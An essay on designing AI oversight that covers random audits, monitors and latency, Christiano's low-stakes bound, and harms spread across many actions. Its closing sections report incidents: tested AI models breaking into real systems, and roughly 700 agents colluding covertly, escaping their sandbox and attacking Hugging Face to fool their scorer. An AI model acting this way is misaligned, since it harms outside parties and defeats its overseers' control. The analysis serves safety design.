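# AI failures that are neither one-off catastrophes nor a steady run of small errors

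## Two kinds of AI failure and the checks that suit each

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting or stopping it when it does harm. People who design oversight often sort failures into two kinds. In a concentrated failure, serious harm comes from so few actions, or comes so fast, that reviewers who look at a sample of the system's work do not catch it in time. For example, an AI agent might copy a company's secret files to an outside server in one afternoon. In a diffuse failure, harm builds up over a long time from many actions that each matter little, as when a coding assistant writes slightly worse code than it could, thousands of times a month. Sampling and correction suit diffuse failures. Concentrated failures need checks that cover every dangerous action and work quickly, preferably before the action takes effect. In a hybrid failure, neither remedy is enough.

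The sorting would matter much less if people could afford to look carefully at everything an AI does. Mostly they can't.

### What it costs to review everything

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, put numbers on the problem. They work at OpenAI, and they built a set of tasks from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks that they published, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the task and 109 minutes to judge an AI's attempt at it. They then costed a simple routine: the AI tries once, an expert reviews the result, and if it is not good enough the expert does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

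M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the AI's working time, R the review time, H the time an expert needs alone, and w the share of attempts that pass.

For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, w was 12.5%, and the routine ran at 0.87 times the speed of an expert working without AI and cost more. For GPT-5, w was 39%, and the routine was 1.12 times as fast as the expert and cost about 15% less. Without the review and repairs, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert.

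Under this formula, because M is tiny, the routine saves time only when w exceeds R/H, which is about 27% here. At GPT-5's speed, even a model whose work always passed would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because the 109 minutes of review would remain. Better models can approach that limit but can't raise it unless the review also gets quicker.

The estimate counts plenty of usable AI work as failure, because an attempt passed only if a grader preferred it to a human professional's work. But it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which could get through if nobody reviewed the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing attempts, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

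Software companies already face this trade-off. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The measure of output was the pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is accepted. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

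Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality did not visibly collapse. However, He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. It also would not include a flaw that nobody has noticed yet.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Developers quoted in the research behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described fatigue and shallow or skipped review. A rule that humans must review everything can therefore lead them to approve most of it without reading it, even though nobody has decided which parts should go unread.

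### Random audits

The alternative is a random audit, a careful, expensive review of a randomly chosen share of an AI's actions, say 2% of them. Random audits are an ordinary idea in public administration. South Australia's public service has more than 130,000 workers, and *The benefits of being random*, by the state's anti-corruption commission, ICAC South Australia, argues for random checks on the ground that nobody can triple-check every officer's work.

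AI systems provide a further reason to choose audits at random. If developers review a system's actions closely only during training, a system that can distinguish training from real use could behave well in training and badly afterwards. Random audits during real use close that gap. The system may detect that it is in use, but it cannot predict which of its actions will be reviewed, so if it misbehaves often, reviewers will see some of the misbehaviour. They may still fail to recognise it, which is a separate and large problem.

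Random audits work best in what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called, in 2021, a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much, so only the system's average behaviour over long periods counts. "Long" means much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. Christiano also gave a formal version, which bounds the damage the system can do before retraining.

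Suppose a customer-service AI receives a new type of complaint and handles it badly. Reviewers sample the new conversations and mark the bad answers, and the developers retrain the system on them. Customers get poor answers for a few weeks, which by assumption does little harm, and then the answers improve. The same thing happens each time the complaints change. Developers normally have to worry that a system trained on past inputs will fail on future ones. In a low-stakes setting they can tolerate these temporary failures and train on hard cases as they arrive, so they don't have to foresee them.

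All of this depends on the reviewers' good judgement. Retraining pushes the system towards whatever they mark as good, so if they cannot see what is wrong with an answer, more data will not fix the fault and may well entrench it. Christiano thought that a low-stakes situation could still be unsafe. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and argued that it could still go badly wrong if people could not understand the pieces.

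### How random audits fail

Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, who work on methods for controlling AI systems that their developers cannot trust, sorted the failures of random audits by which improvement would have prevented the harm.

In an auditing failure, a reviewer looks at a bad action and does not recognise it as bad. In a low-stakes setting, random audits can fail only in this way, because over a long period they sample many bad actions and nothing terrible happens in the meantime. Auditing failures can also be sudden and grave. For example, an AI might break into its developer's servers in a few steps that the best available reviewers would read and approve.

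A failure is concentrated if competent reviewers would have caught the harm but did not review the bad actions in time. Either the audit never drew those actions (a sampling failure), or it drew them and the reviewers finished too late (a latency failure). *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying difficulty: an AI in use takes far too many actions for trusted people to review them all, but a short sequence may be enough for a catastrophe. Its example is an AI that smuggles out the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model capable of developing biological weapons.

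#### Too rare to be drawn

The chance of a sampling failure is easy to work out. Suppose reviewers draw each action independently with probability p, and the AI takes n bad actions. Each bad action escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the audit draws at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p = 2% and reviewers recognise every bad action they see, they have a 2% chance of catching a single bad action and about an 87% chance of catching at least one of a hundred. The table gives the chance of at least one catch for some other cases.

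| Bad actions (n) | Audit rate 2% | Audit rate 10% | Audit rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 6 | 11% | 47% | 98% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random audits suit diffuse failures because, as each column shows, they are more likely to catch a failure when n is large. The top row shows that they are much less effective against a harm that takes one action. Even if reviewers read half of everything, which would be too expensive for most uses, they would miss that action half the time.

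Reviewers also miss some of the bad actions they read. If they recognise a bad action with probability q, pq replaces p in the formula. Greenblatt and Roger give an example in which a catastrophe takes ten bad actions, the audit draws each with probability 1/5, and reviewers recognise one in four of those they read. The chance of catching at least one is then about 40%. Perfect recognition would raise it to 89%, and reading everything with the same reviewers would raise it to 94%. A failure like this is both an auditing failure and a sampling failure, so the audit's designers could sensibly spend money on improving recognition or on reading more actions.

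Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of its Claude models' hacking skills, run in environments that the company wrongly believed were sealed off from the internet. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to a total of three outside organisations. In four of those runs the model obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

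A 2% random audit would have meant reading about 2,800 runs, and by the formula it would have had only about an 11% chance of including at least one of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but the audit's chance of catching them is the same in both cases. The company found all three incidents by the day after the review began, which is surely too fast for people to have read every run carefully.

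#### Too fast for review

Latency failures do their damage before reviewers can respond, so a higher audit rate does not help with them. Many copies of an AI can act at the same moment, either because they communicate or because they all respond to the same cue, such as a date. The audit may sample dozens of the bad actions and still fail to prevent the damage if it is complete before anyone has finished reading the first.

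The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, came close to this pattern. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the platform's systems. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part over six days. A 2% audit would almost certainly have included at least one of them, since the chance of missing all 700 is less than one in a million. The difficulty was catching them in time. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the agents gained administrator rights across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI realised only on July 20 that its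 own agents were responsible.

Faster review is not enough if nobody acts on what it finds. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company had missed and failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments.

#### What helps against each

Developers can guard against sampling failures by running a cheap automated monitor over every action and sending the most suspicious ones to the expensive reviewers. If the monitor can tell which actions matter, this raises p in the formula for those actions and leaves it low for the rest. Developers can also restrict what the AI can access, so that a catastrophe takes more steps or more attempts, which raises n.

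Limiting communication between copies of the AI, and pausing the system when the monitor flags far more than usual, can help against latency failures. Where one action could be catastrophic, the review has to come before the action takes effect, so the work has to wait for the reviewer. These measures don't make reviewers better at recognising bad actions, so addressing auditing failures requires spending money on the review itself, for instance on more time per item or AI tools that help people judge work they could not judge alone.

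An organisation would probably combine several of these checks in layers. An automated monitor might pass doubtful actions to a person with five minutes to review them, who would pass the worst to someone with two hours. From there they could go to a team of three with two days, and then to a whole department for months. The type of failure then depends on the layer. If a quick reviewer refers an odd action upwards and the damage is done while the team is still reviewing it, that is a latency failure for the team's review, even though the quick review was on time.

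### Failures that fit neither kind

Researchers dispute whether two kinds of failure can cover everything, but some cases plainly strain the two remedies:

- An AI agent writes two pieces of code a month apart, each sound alone, and their conflicting assumptions together let an intruder past the login page.
- An AI that schedules operations in a hospital double-books a surgeon a few times a week, too often for staff to recheck every booking and at too high a cost for the system to learn by repeating the mistake.
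- An AI that controls wells near a coast pumps slightly too much water every day, and the first salt shows up in the measurements after the aquifer is past saving.
- A coding agent hides a flaw in a widely used program, where it does no harm at all until someone exploits it two years later.

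## How to work out where a failure falls

To work out where a failure falls, a designer needs to know how much harm one action can do, how soon the developers can correct the system, and how many actions the system will take. Christiano's formal version of the low-stakes setting is a good place to start because it has a symbol for each of these, but it leaves out some things that matter for review.

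### Christiano's model

In the model, an AI receives a sequence of inputs and produces one output for each. There are four quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility (roughly, how well people can expect things to go overall) if the AI outputs y at time t and is aligned from then on. An aligned AI is one that tries to do what people want.
- ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, which is the largest possible difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) for any two outputs.
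- k is the delay before training catches up. The developers can train the AI on everything up to time t before it makes decision t + k.
- T is the number of decisions.

The target is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned AI would achieve, where O means "at most some constant times". Since √T grows more slowly than T, an AI that meets the target loses less per decision, on average, the longer it stays in use.

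ρ depends on the worst output that the AI could produce, so a good track record does nothing to lower it. In 2021 Christiano told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, to imagine a system that works well but decides to start killing everyone in one out of every quadrillion decisions. Its average behaviour would look excellent right up to that decision. Restricting what the AI can access does lower ρ, because it removes some of the worst outputs.

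k counts decisions rather than days. If developers need one day to correct a system, k is 1 for a system that makes one decision a day and 1,000 for a system that makes a thousand. Running twice as many copies for the same number of days doubles both k and T, which makes ρk√T about 2.8 times as large.

### Which parts of the argument are proved

Christiano first shows that the total loss is the sum of the losses at each decision, then argues that training keeps this sum small.

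Suppose an AI runs a project that would be worth 100 if every decision were aligned. Its first decision lowers the expected value to 97, its second changes nothing, and its third lowers the value to 95. The losses are 3, 0 and 2, which add up to 5, the gap between 100 and 95.

For the general case, write y[t] for the AI's actual output and y\*[t] for the aligned one. U[t](y[t]) already assumes that the AI is aligned after time t, so its next output is y\*[t+1], and therefore

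U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]).

Now add up the per-step losses, U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), from t = 1 to T. All the terms in the middle cancel, which leaves

U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T]).

The first term is the utility of an AI that is aligned throughout, and the second is the utility that people actually get.

This step is exact and holds for any kind of AI. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, use a close counterpart, the performance difference lemma, which they credit to Kakade and Langford. One awkward consequence is that if a plan does harm only at its hundredth step, the model assigns the whole loss to that step, because an AI that became aligned after step 99 would stop.

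The second step comes from online learning, the study of systems that learn while they act. Mathematicians have proved it for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill never leads into a dip that is not the lowest. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) analyses a simple method that moves the system's settings a little way downhill after each decision. The method's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed setting by at most

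(3/2)GD√T,

where G limits how steep the losses are and D is the width of the range of settings. GD is a ceiling on how much one decision can matter, so it plays the part of ρ. The textbook also proves that no method can guarantee better than a constant times GD√T for convex losses in general, even when the situations come from a fixed distribution. A cleverer training method can't get rid of the √T unless the losses have some more helpful shape.

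Christiano acknowledged that neural networks don't have convex losses, so he gave a heuristic argument. If training fails to find the best network, he argued, this should hurt aligned and unaligned AIs alike, so the fair comparison is with the best network that training can find. He added that any satisfactory alignment method would already have to explain why an aligned network is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. A smaller gap is that the usual bounds compare the system with one fixed setting, whereas he compares it with an aligned version that changes as the AI changes. He expected similar methods to cover this, and said he would change his mind if experiments went against him.

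More recent theory makes the heuristic look less safe. *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* (2026) proves that the downhill method keeps its √T bound for one structured class of non-convex losses, but can keep losing at a steady rate when certain geometric conditions fail. *Continuous-time Online Learning via Mean-Field Neural Networks* (2026), which studies an idealised kind of network, concludes that we should not in general expect losses to grow more slowly than T when they are non-convex and the environment keeps changing. Christiano wanted online training to cope with a changing environment. Neither result refutes him, since neither tests his comparison with the best network that training can find, but his bound remains an assumption for neural networks.

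The constant hidden by big-O notation is another problem. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) cites a √T bound for some networks. The bound includes a factor raised to a power proportional to L, the number of layers, so for a deep network it could be too large to be useful in practice.

Retraining can also make a system worse. Cheng and Boots describe a system that picks a number x and uses it for two decisions in a row. The situation at the second decision is ten times the first choice, and the loss is the square of the gap between that situation and the second choice. Choosing 0 gives a loss of 0. If the system starts at 1 and its developers keep retraining it on all the situations it has met, it moves to 10, then 55, then 220, and the loss rises every time. Each retraining problem is convex, but the system's choices create the situations it learns from, and each new version makes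 them more extreme. If the multiplier is below 1, the same procedure settles at 0. The loss in this example grows without limit, which a fixed ρ would rule out, so the example is more a warning about retraining than a counterexample to Christiano.

Finally, the argument assumes that developers can compute U exactly. Christiano didn't think they could, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later. He was willing to settle for an AI that does as well as an aligned one by people's best estimate when the decision is made.

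### A worked example

Suppose the constant is 1, one decision can lose at most a millionth of everything at stake (ρ = 0.000001), and the AI makes a million decisions (T = 1,000,000). Then √T = 1,000 and ρ√T = 0.1%.

If k = 10, the bound is 1% of everything at stake, which many organisations could probably tolerate. If k = 1,000, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative because a million decisions that were all as bad as possible would lose no more than that. The number of decisions and the harm each can do are the same in both cases, so the longer delay alone moves the second case out of low stakes. In general, with the constant at 1, the bound is informative only if k is smaller than √T.

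A meaningless bound doesn't mean that the AI will destroy everything, only that the guarantee no longer rules this out. And the guarantee may be looser than it needs to be. For convex losses, Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, give a rate of roughly √(T + total delay), where the total adds up how late the feedback on every decision was. If all feedback is equally late, the bound becomes about ρ√(kT), so the delay enters under the root:

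| Delay (k) | Christiano's target, ρk√T | Rate for convex losses, ρ√(kT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 3% |

At k = 1,000, a designer might face a possible loss of 3% or have no guarantee at all, depending on the rate. Nobody has proved the better rate for neural networks in general, so I would not rest a safety argument on it. The constant matters just as much, because if it were 1,000 instead of 1, Christiano's bound would already be meaningless at k = 1.

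The bound is also most reassuring over very long periods, and some feedback is too slow for developers to benefit from this. Greenblatt and Roger point out that if developers need a year to see how decisions turn out, they will get only a few such years to learn from.

### What the model leaves out

To choose between kinds of review, a designer needs three more quantities.

The first thing to work out is how many bad actions the harm requires. The model adds up losses regardless of how many chances reviewers had to step in. The number of bad actions is crucial for a random audit, because each additional one gives the audit another chance to sample a bad action.

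A designer also needs to know whether a reviewer can recognise a bad action by looking at it alone. Some harms are visible only when the reviewer sees several actions together.

The last is the time until the point of no return, after which nobody can undo the damage with acceptable effort or expense. k measures how long training takes to catch up, but not whether the correction will still help by then. Suppose an AI deletes customer records and the company keeps backups for 30 days. If a reviewer notices on day 20, staff can restore the records. By day 40 the backups are gone, so retraining will stop further deletions but won't bring anything back. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) calls learning purely by trial and error hopeless when any untried action might be disastrous.

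### The questions, in order

With these quantities, a designer can classify a failure by asking whether each of the two usual remedies would work. Random audits are worth trying first because they take less work than checking everything.

1. What is the harm, and what counts as one action? The later answers depend on this choice, so the designer should write it down.
2. Could the best available reviewers recognise the harm if they had the whole record and plenty of time? If not, this is an auditing failure, and the designer has to improve the review itself before the remaining questions are any use.
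3. Could those reviewers recognise a bad action by looking at it alone? If not, the failure is hybrid, because random audits and checks on every action both normally judge actions one at a time.
4. How many bad actions does serious harm need, and is the audit likely to draw one and the reviewer to recognise it? The formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ, gives the chance.
5. Would the review and the correction be finished before the point of no return?
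6. Is the loss acceptable while the system learns? A designer can start with ρk, the most that can go wrong before training catches up, and then allow for this happening more than once. If the audit is likely to catch a bad action, the correction comes in time and this loss is acceptable, the failure is diffuse.
7. If random audits fall short on any of these counts, can people or monitors check every dangerous action before it takes effect, at a price that leaves the AI worth using? If they can, the failure is concentrated. If they can't, it is hybrid.

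The table applies the questions to six failures from the previous section, assuming a 2% audit rate. In each case, the reviewers could recognise the harm if they had the whole record. A dash means an earlier answer made the question unnecessary.

| Failure | Bad action recognisable alone? | Audit likely to catch one? | Correction in time? | Loss while learning acceptable? | Affordable to check every dangerous action first? | Kind |
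|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant writes slightly worse code thousands of times a month | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Diffuse |
| An agent copies secret files to an outside server in one afternoon | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Concentrated |
| Two pieces of code, each sound alone, together let an intruder past the login page | No | – | – | – | – | Hybrid |
| A scheduling AI double-books a surgeon a few times a week | Yes | Yes, within months | Yes | No | No | Hybrid |
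| An AI pumps slightly too much water from coastal wells every day | Yes, once the measurements are in | Yes | No | No | No | Hybrid |
| A coding agent hides a flaw that someone exploits two years later | Yes, with enough time | No | Only if the audit draws it | No | No | Hybrid |

Some of these answers are guesses about a typical case, and a real organisation might answer differently. The file-copying failure is concentrated because large transfers to unknown servers are rare enough that a company can hold each one for approval. If the AI's job were to send thousands of large files to new customers every day, the company might not be able to check each one, and the failure would be hybrid. Staff could easily review each day's pumping from the wells in advance, but they would not know how much was too much until the salt appeared.

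A remedy is unsuitable if the answer to even one of its test questions is no. The case of the double-booked surgeon passes most of the tests for a diffuse failure, since reviewers would eventually see the mistakes and developers could correct them. But random audits would not be enough, because the mistakes would do too much harm in the meantime.

### What counts as one action

The sorting can go wrong at the first question, which is what counts as one action. Suppose an AI writes the refund rules for an online shop, and ordinary software applies them to 10,000 refunds a day of up to $200 each. A bad rule could cost up to $2 million a day. If each rule counts as one action, a single bad action can cause all the harm, and a 2% audit will nearly always miss it. The failure is concentrated, and since the AI writes few rules, staff can check each one before it takes effect. If each refund counts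 as one action, causing the same harm takes thousands of bad actions. A 2% audit covers 200 refunds a day, so reviewers will probably notice the fault on the first day. If the shop can bear a day's losses, the failure is diffuse.

Both descriptions are accurate accounts of the same shop and the same AI, and each suggests a check that would work. A designer who considers only one of them may pay for the more expensive check, or conclude that no check is available.

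Christiano's bound has the same ambiguity. Take the example with k = 1,000, where the bound was 100%, and call each block of 1,000 decisions one action. One action can now cost a thousandth of everything at stake, and there are 1,000 actions. Feedback on a block is complete only at the end of the next block, so k = 2. The bound becomes

0.001 × 2 × √1,000 ≈ 6%.

The bound has fallen from 100% to 6%, even though the system and the delay in its feedback are the same. This suggests that much of the original 100% came from the way the formula handles delay, which fits the 3% that Qiu and colleagues' rate gives. Making the blocks longer eventually raises the bound again, to 63% at 100,000 decisions per block.

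The unit of review, or whatever a reviewer judges as one item, also affects what the reviewer can recognise. In the interview with Filan, Christiano imagined an AI that writes his emails. He could judge each email when it is sent, judge the whole exchange after his friend replies, or look back after three years and ask whether the AI's decisions had helped build a lasting friendship. The longer view makes it easier for him to tell good from bad because he can see what happened, but he waits longer for feedback and the AI has more room to manipulate whatever he uses to measure success.

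A longer unit can let reviewers recognise a harm that nobody could recognise in a shorter one, but too late. It is sensible to start with the smallest unit at which reviewers can recognise the harm, since anything longer adds delay. The designer should then sort the failure again, using as the unit any single decision that controls many others, such as a refund rule.

### When review gets faster or slower

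A failure can also change class even when the AI stays the same. Suppose many copies of an AI together take 300 bad actions an hour, and the damage becomes permanent after 500. Reviewers audit a random 2% of actions and recognise every bad action they read. On average, the first bad action in their sample will be the fiftieth one taken.

If a review takes two hours, the copies take another 600 bad actions while the reviewer is reading. The damage is permanent before anybody responds, so the failure is concentrated. If a review takes two minutes, they take about 10 more, and the reviewer can stop them after roughly 60 in total. If 60 bad actions do only minor harm, random audits are enough and the failure is diffuse. Greenblatt and Roger make the same point about instant review, with which a 2% audit would be enough to catch hundreds of copies acting together.

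Change in the other direction is easier to miss because it can happen without anyone changing the AI. At the company that He and colleagues followed, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled in little more than a year. If that makes reviewers slower, a failure that random audits used to handle can become concentrated. The same can happen if the company runs more copies of the AI, since together they take more actions during each review.

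A failure's class depends on the system of oversight, so designers who record the class should also record the audit rate, how long review and correction take, the number of copies and the unit of review. They should classify the failure again when any of these changes.

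## Small actions that do harm only together

In a joint failure, the harm comes from a set of actions, none of which does serious harm or looks harmful alone. Reviewers who judge actions one at a time are badly placed to stop it, because they could read every action carefully, approve each for good reasons, and still let the harm happen.

How much damage people can prevent by stepping in partway depends on whether it all comes at the end or builds up as the AI acts.

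### Thresholds and ratchets

Suppose an AI takes ten steps that together destroy something worth 100. In a threshold case, people can repair everything until the last step. Say that undoing each of the first nine steps takes effort worth 0.1. In a ratchet case, each step permanently destroys 10 of the 100.

Christiano's model measures the loss from each decision assuming the AI is aligned from then on. In the threshold case, an AI that became aligned after step nine would undo its nine steps and stop, leaving 99.1 of the original 100. The first nine steps therefore lose 0.1 each, and the tenth loses 99.1. In the ratchet case, every step loses 10. The total loss is 100 in both cases, but ρ, the largest loss one decision can cause, is about ten times as large in the threshold case.

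Stopping the AI after step five saves 50 in the ratchet case and 99.5 in the threshold case. People save more the earlier they act in the ratchet case, but in the threshold case catching the AI at step nine is almost as good as catching it at step one.

Suppose reviewers auditing the AI have the same chance, c, of catching each step just after it happens, and can stop the AI immediately. Ignoring the small repair costs, the expected loss is 100(1 − c)⁹ with a threshold and 10(1 − (1 − c)¹⁰)/c with a ratchet.

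| Chance of catching each step (c) | Expected loss, threshold | Expected loss, ratchet |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83 | 91 |
| 20% | 13 | 45 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 20 |

The threshold case is easier for reviewers who can recognise the early steps. If they can't, c is zero until the last step and they lose everything.

This is also why the formal answer helps overseers so little. The model puts nearly all the loss on the tenth step, which implies that overseers should guard that step. But U, the utility in the model, depends on everything that has happened so far, including the nine earlier steps. An overseer who did not recognise those steps as preparation cannot know that this action is the tenth.

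If the ten actions work in any order, the model assigns the loss to whichever comes last, and the same action would have added a loss of 0.1 if it had come third. A reviewer or monitor therefore can't find the dangerous step by examining each action alone. They would have to compare every action with everything that came before it, the laborious work the designer was hoping to avoid.

A ratchet is less of a problem in this way because each step does some damage of its own. A ratchet is an ordinary diffuse failure if reviewers can recognise the small losses and developers can correct the AI soon enough.

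### Two sound pieces that are unsafe together

The simplest threshold case has two steps. An AI writes code that passes on whatever a user types, because it assumes the receiving code will check it. A month later the AI writes the receiving code and assumes the sender has already checked the input. Each choice is reasonable if the other piece of code does the checking, so a reviewer could sensibly approve either one. Together they leave the input unchecked, which lets an intruder past the login page.

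Small actions can combine to do harm without anyone intending it. OpenAI notes in an August 2026 technical report that accidental security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks.

Reviewers can recognise this kind of harm only by looking at several actions together, so random audits of single actions are very bad at catching it. An audit that samples 2% of actions will draw both actions in a harmful pair 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,500. If the harm takes three actions, the audit will draw all three once in 125,000. To have an even chance of drawing both actions in a pair, reviewers would need to read about 71% of all actions.

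The odds improve if there are many pieces and any two of them are enough to reveal the harm. With n pieces and an audit rate of p, the chance of drawing at least two is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

If a harm is split into 50 pieces and 2% of actions are audited, the chance of drawing at least two pieces is about 26%. But drawing two pieces helps only if someone compares them. If the AI has taken 10,000 actions, a 2% sample contains about 200, which make 19,900 pairs. If ten reviewers divide the sample at random, two given pieces reach the same reviewer only about one time in ten. Even then, the reviewer has to remember the first piece while reading the second, perhaps weeks later.

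### What to review as one item

Reviewers could instead read 2% of projects in full. If all the pieces belong to one project, reviewers will see them together 2% of the time, however many pieces there are.

| Pieces | Audit of 2% of actions: at least two drawn | Audit of 2% of actions: all drawn | Audit of 2% of projects: all drawn together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.6% | Practically never | 2% |
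| 50 | 26% | Practically never | 2% |
| 100 | 60% | Practically never | 2% |

When a harm is split across two actions in the same project, reviewing a random 2% of whole projects is 50 times as likely to show both actions as reviewing a random 2% of single actions. The amount of reading is about the same if the projects are of similar size. When the harm is split across twelve or more actions, the sample of single actions is more likely than the sample of projects to include at least two of them, though reviewers would still have only fragments.

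Auditing whole projects has drawbacks beyond the delay that comes with any longer unit of review. Reviewers may overlook two conflicting lines among thousands. If 2% of projects are audited and reviewers notice the conflict half the time, the chance of catching it falls from 2% to 1%. At this rate, an organisation with ten projects a year would audit only one every five years, so it would need to audit a much larger share for the audits to be useful.

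A sample of single actions covers many parts of the AI's work, so single actions are the better unit of review for any harm that a reviewer can recognise in one action. A session, meaning everything an AI does in one continuous run, is a compromise. It shows how the AI got from one action to the next, but if the AI wrote two pieces of code a month apart that are harmful only together, a session would not show both.

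Another option is to review the current state of the system, regardless of who changed what and when. The unsafe combination stays in the program once both changes are in place, so a tester who attacks the login page can find it without seeing either change. OpenAI recommends something similar, in which AI systems continually try to break a system's most important security properties. This approach works only for harms that leave a trace in the system, and the testers have to know which properties to test.

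I expect most designers to need more than one unit of review. They might audit single actions at random, and also have someone review everything that touches the login page, as one item, before each release. That reviewer can recognise the two pieces of code as a single bad item. If there are few such items, the organisation can probably check them all, which turns the hybrid failure into a concentrated one. This requires naming the critical parts in advance, and it fails if the pieces sit in two projects that nobody thinks of as connected.

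### Choices that the overseer doesn't care about

An AI trying to cause a joint failure would have many opportunities, because most requests leave many choices up to it. Someone who asks for a login page doesn't usually care how the AI names its variables or which of several good designs it picks.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats this as an open research problem in its alignment team's 2025 agenda. For open-ended work such as coding or research advice, the team expects the number of valid solutions to grow exponentially with the length of the input. An AI could meet every request while choosing solutions that prepare a planted vulnerability, making later attacks easier, or that leave hidden messages.

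Suppose there are 20 acceptable ways to write each of the two pieces of code, and just one of the 400 combinations is unsafe. An AI that picks at random will choose the unsafe combination once in 400 attempts on average, but an AI that is looking for it can choose it every time. A reviewer who judges the pieces separately will have no reason to object to either.

The team wants a method that makes the AI's choice random in the right way, which it calls "unexploitable search". It proposes testing several training methods that push a model to spread its choices widely, using tasks with a hidden adversarial goal. One difficulty is deciding which options the random choice covers, because an AI that draws up the list itself can leave out the safe ones.

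UK AISI points out that guarantees from learning theory usually allow a small share of failures and treat them as random, but a sufficiently advanced AI might control where they occur. If 1% of an AI's 5,000 code changes are faulty, that is 50 changes. Random faults would probably have little to do with each other, but if the AI chose them, all 50 could serve one purpose without changing the measured error rate.

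### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a real case of many AI agents achieving something together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

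OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. The roughly 700 attackers were among these 1,200 agents. Of 533 agents already using the store for messages when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

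Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI describes the attack more simply, as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues' account better explains why so many agents joined, because a trick that fooled the scorer would help all of them, while a solution would help only those with the same task.

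#### Which acts looked bad alone

The earliest acts looked fairly innocent. On May 12, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in the shared store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating the first message board. They did this with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any security flaw.

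OpenAI later wiped the store, and on July 8 an agent started the board at the centre of the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that agents could write on it with only the minimal permissions they need to install packages. The first message asked for ideas about a task. A reviewer who saw only that message might have thought it odd but would have had little reason to expect an attack on another company.

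The later acts were flagrant. In June, agents took administrator control of the shared store. On July 10, an agent found other people's Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents to use. On July 11, agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face and then ran their own commands on its servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sums up the sequence in four parts. Only the first, unauthorised communication, could pass as harmless. The others were exploiting flaws in shared infrastructure, accessing the internet and accessing other organisations' systems.

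By July 11, a competent reviewer could have recognised the harm from the record of any one of hundreds of agents, so the incident was not purely a joint failure. Many of those records included explicit reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the agent's task.

#### What the agents did together

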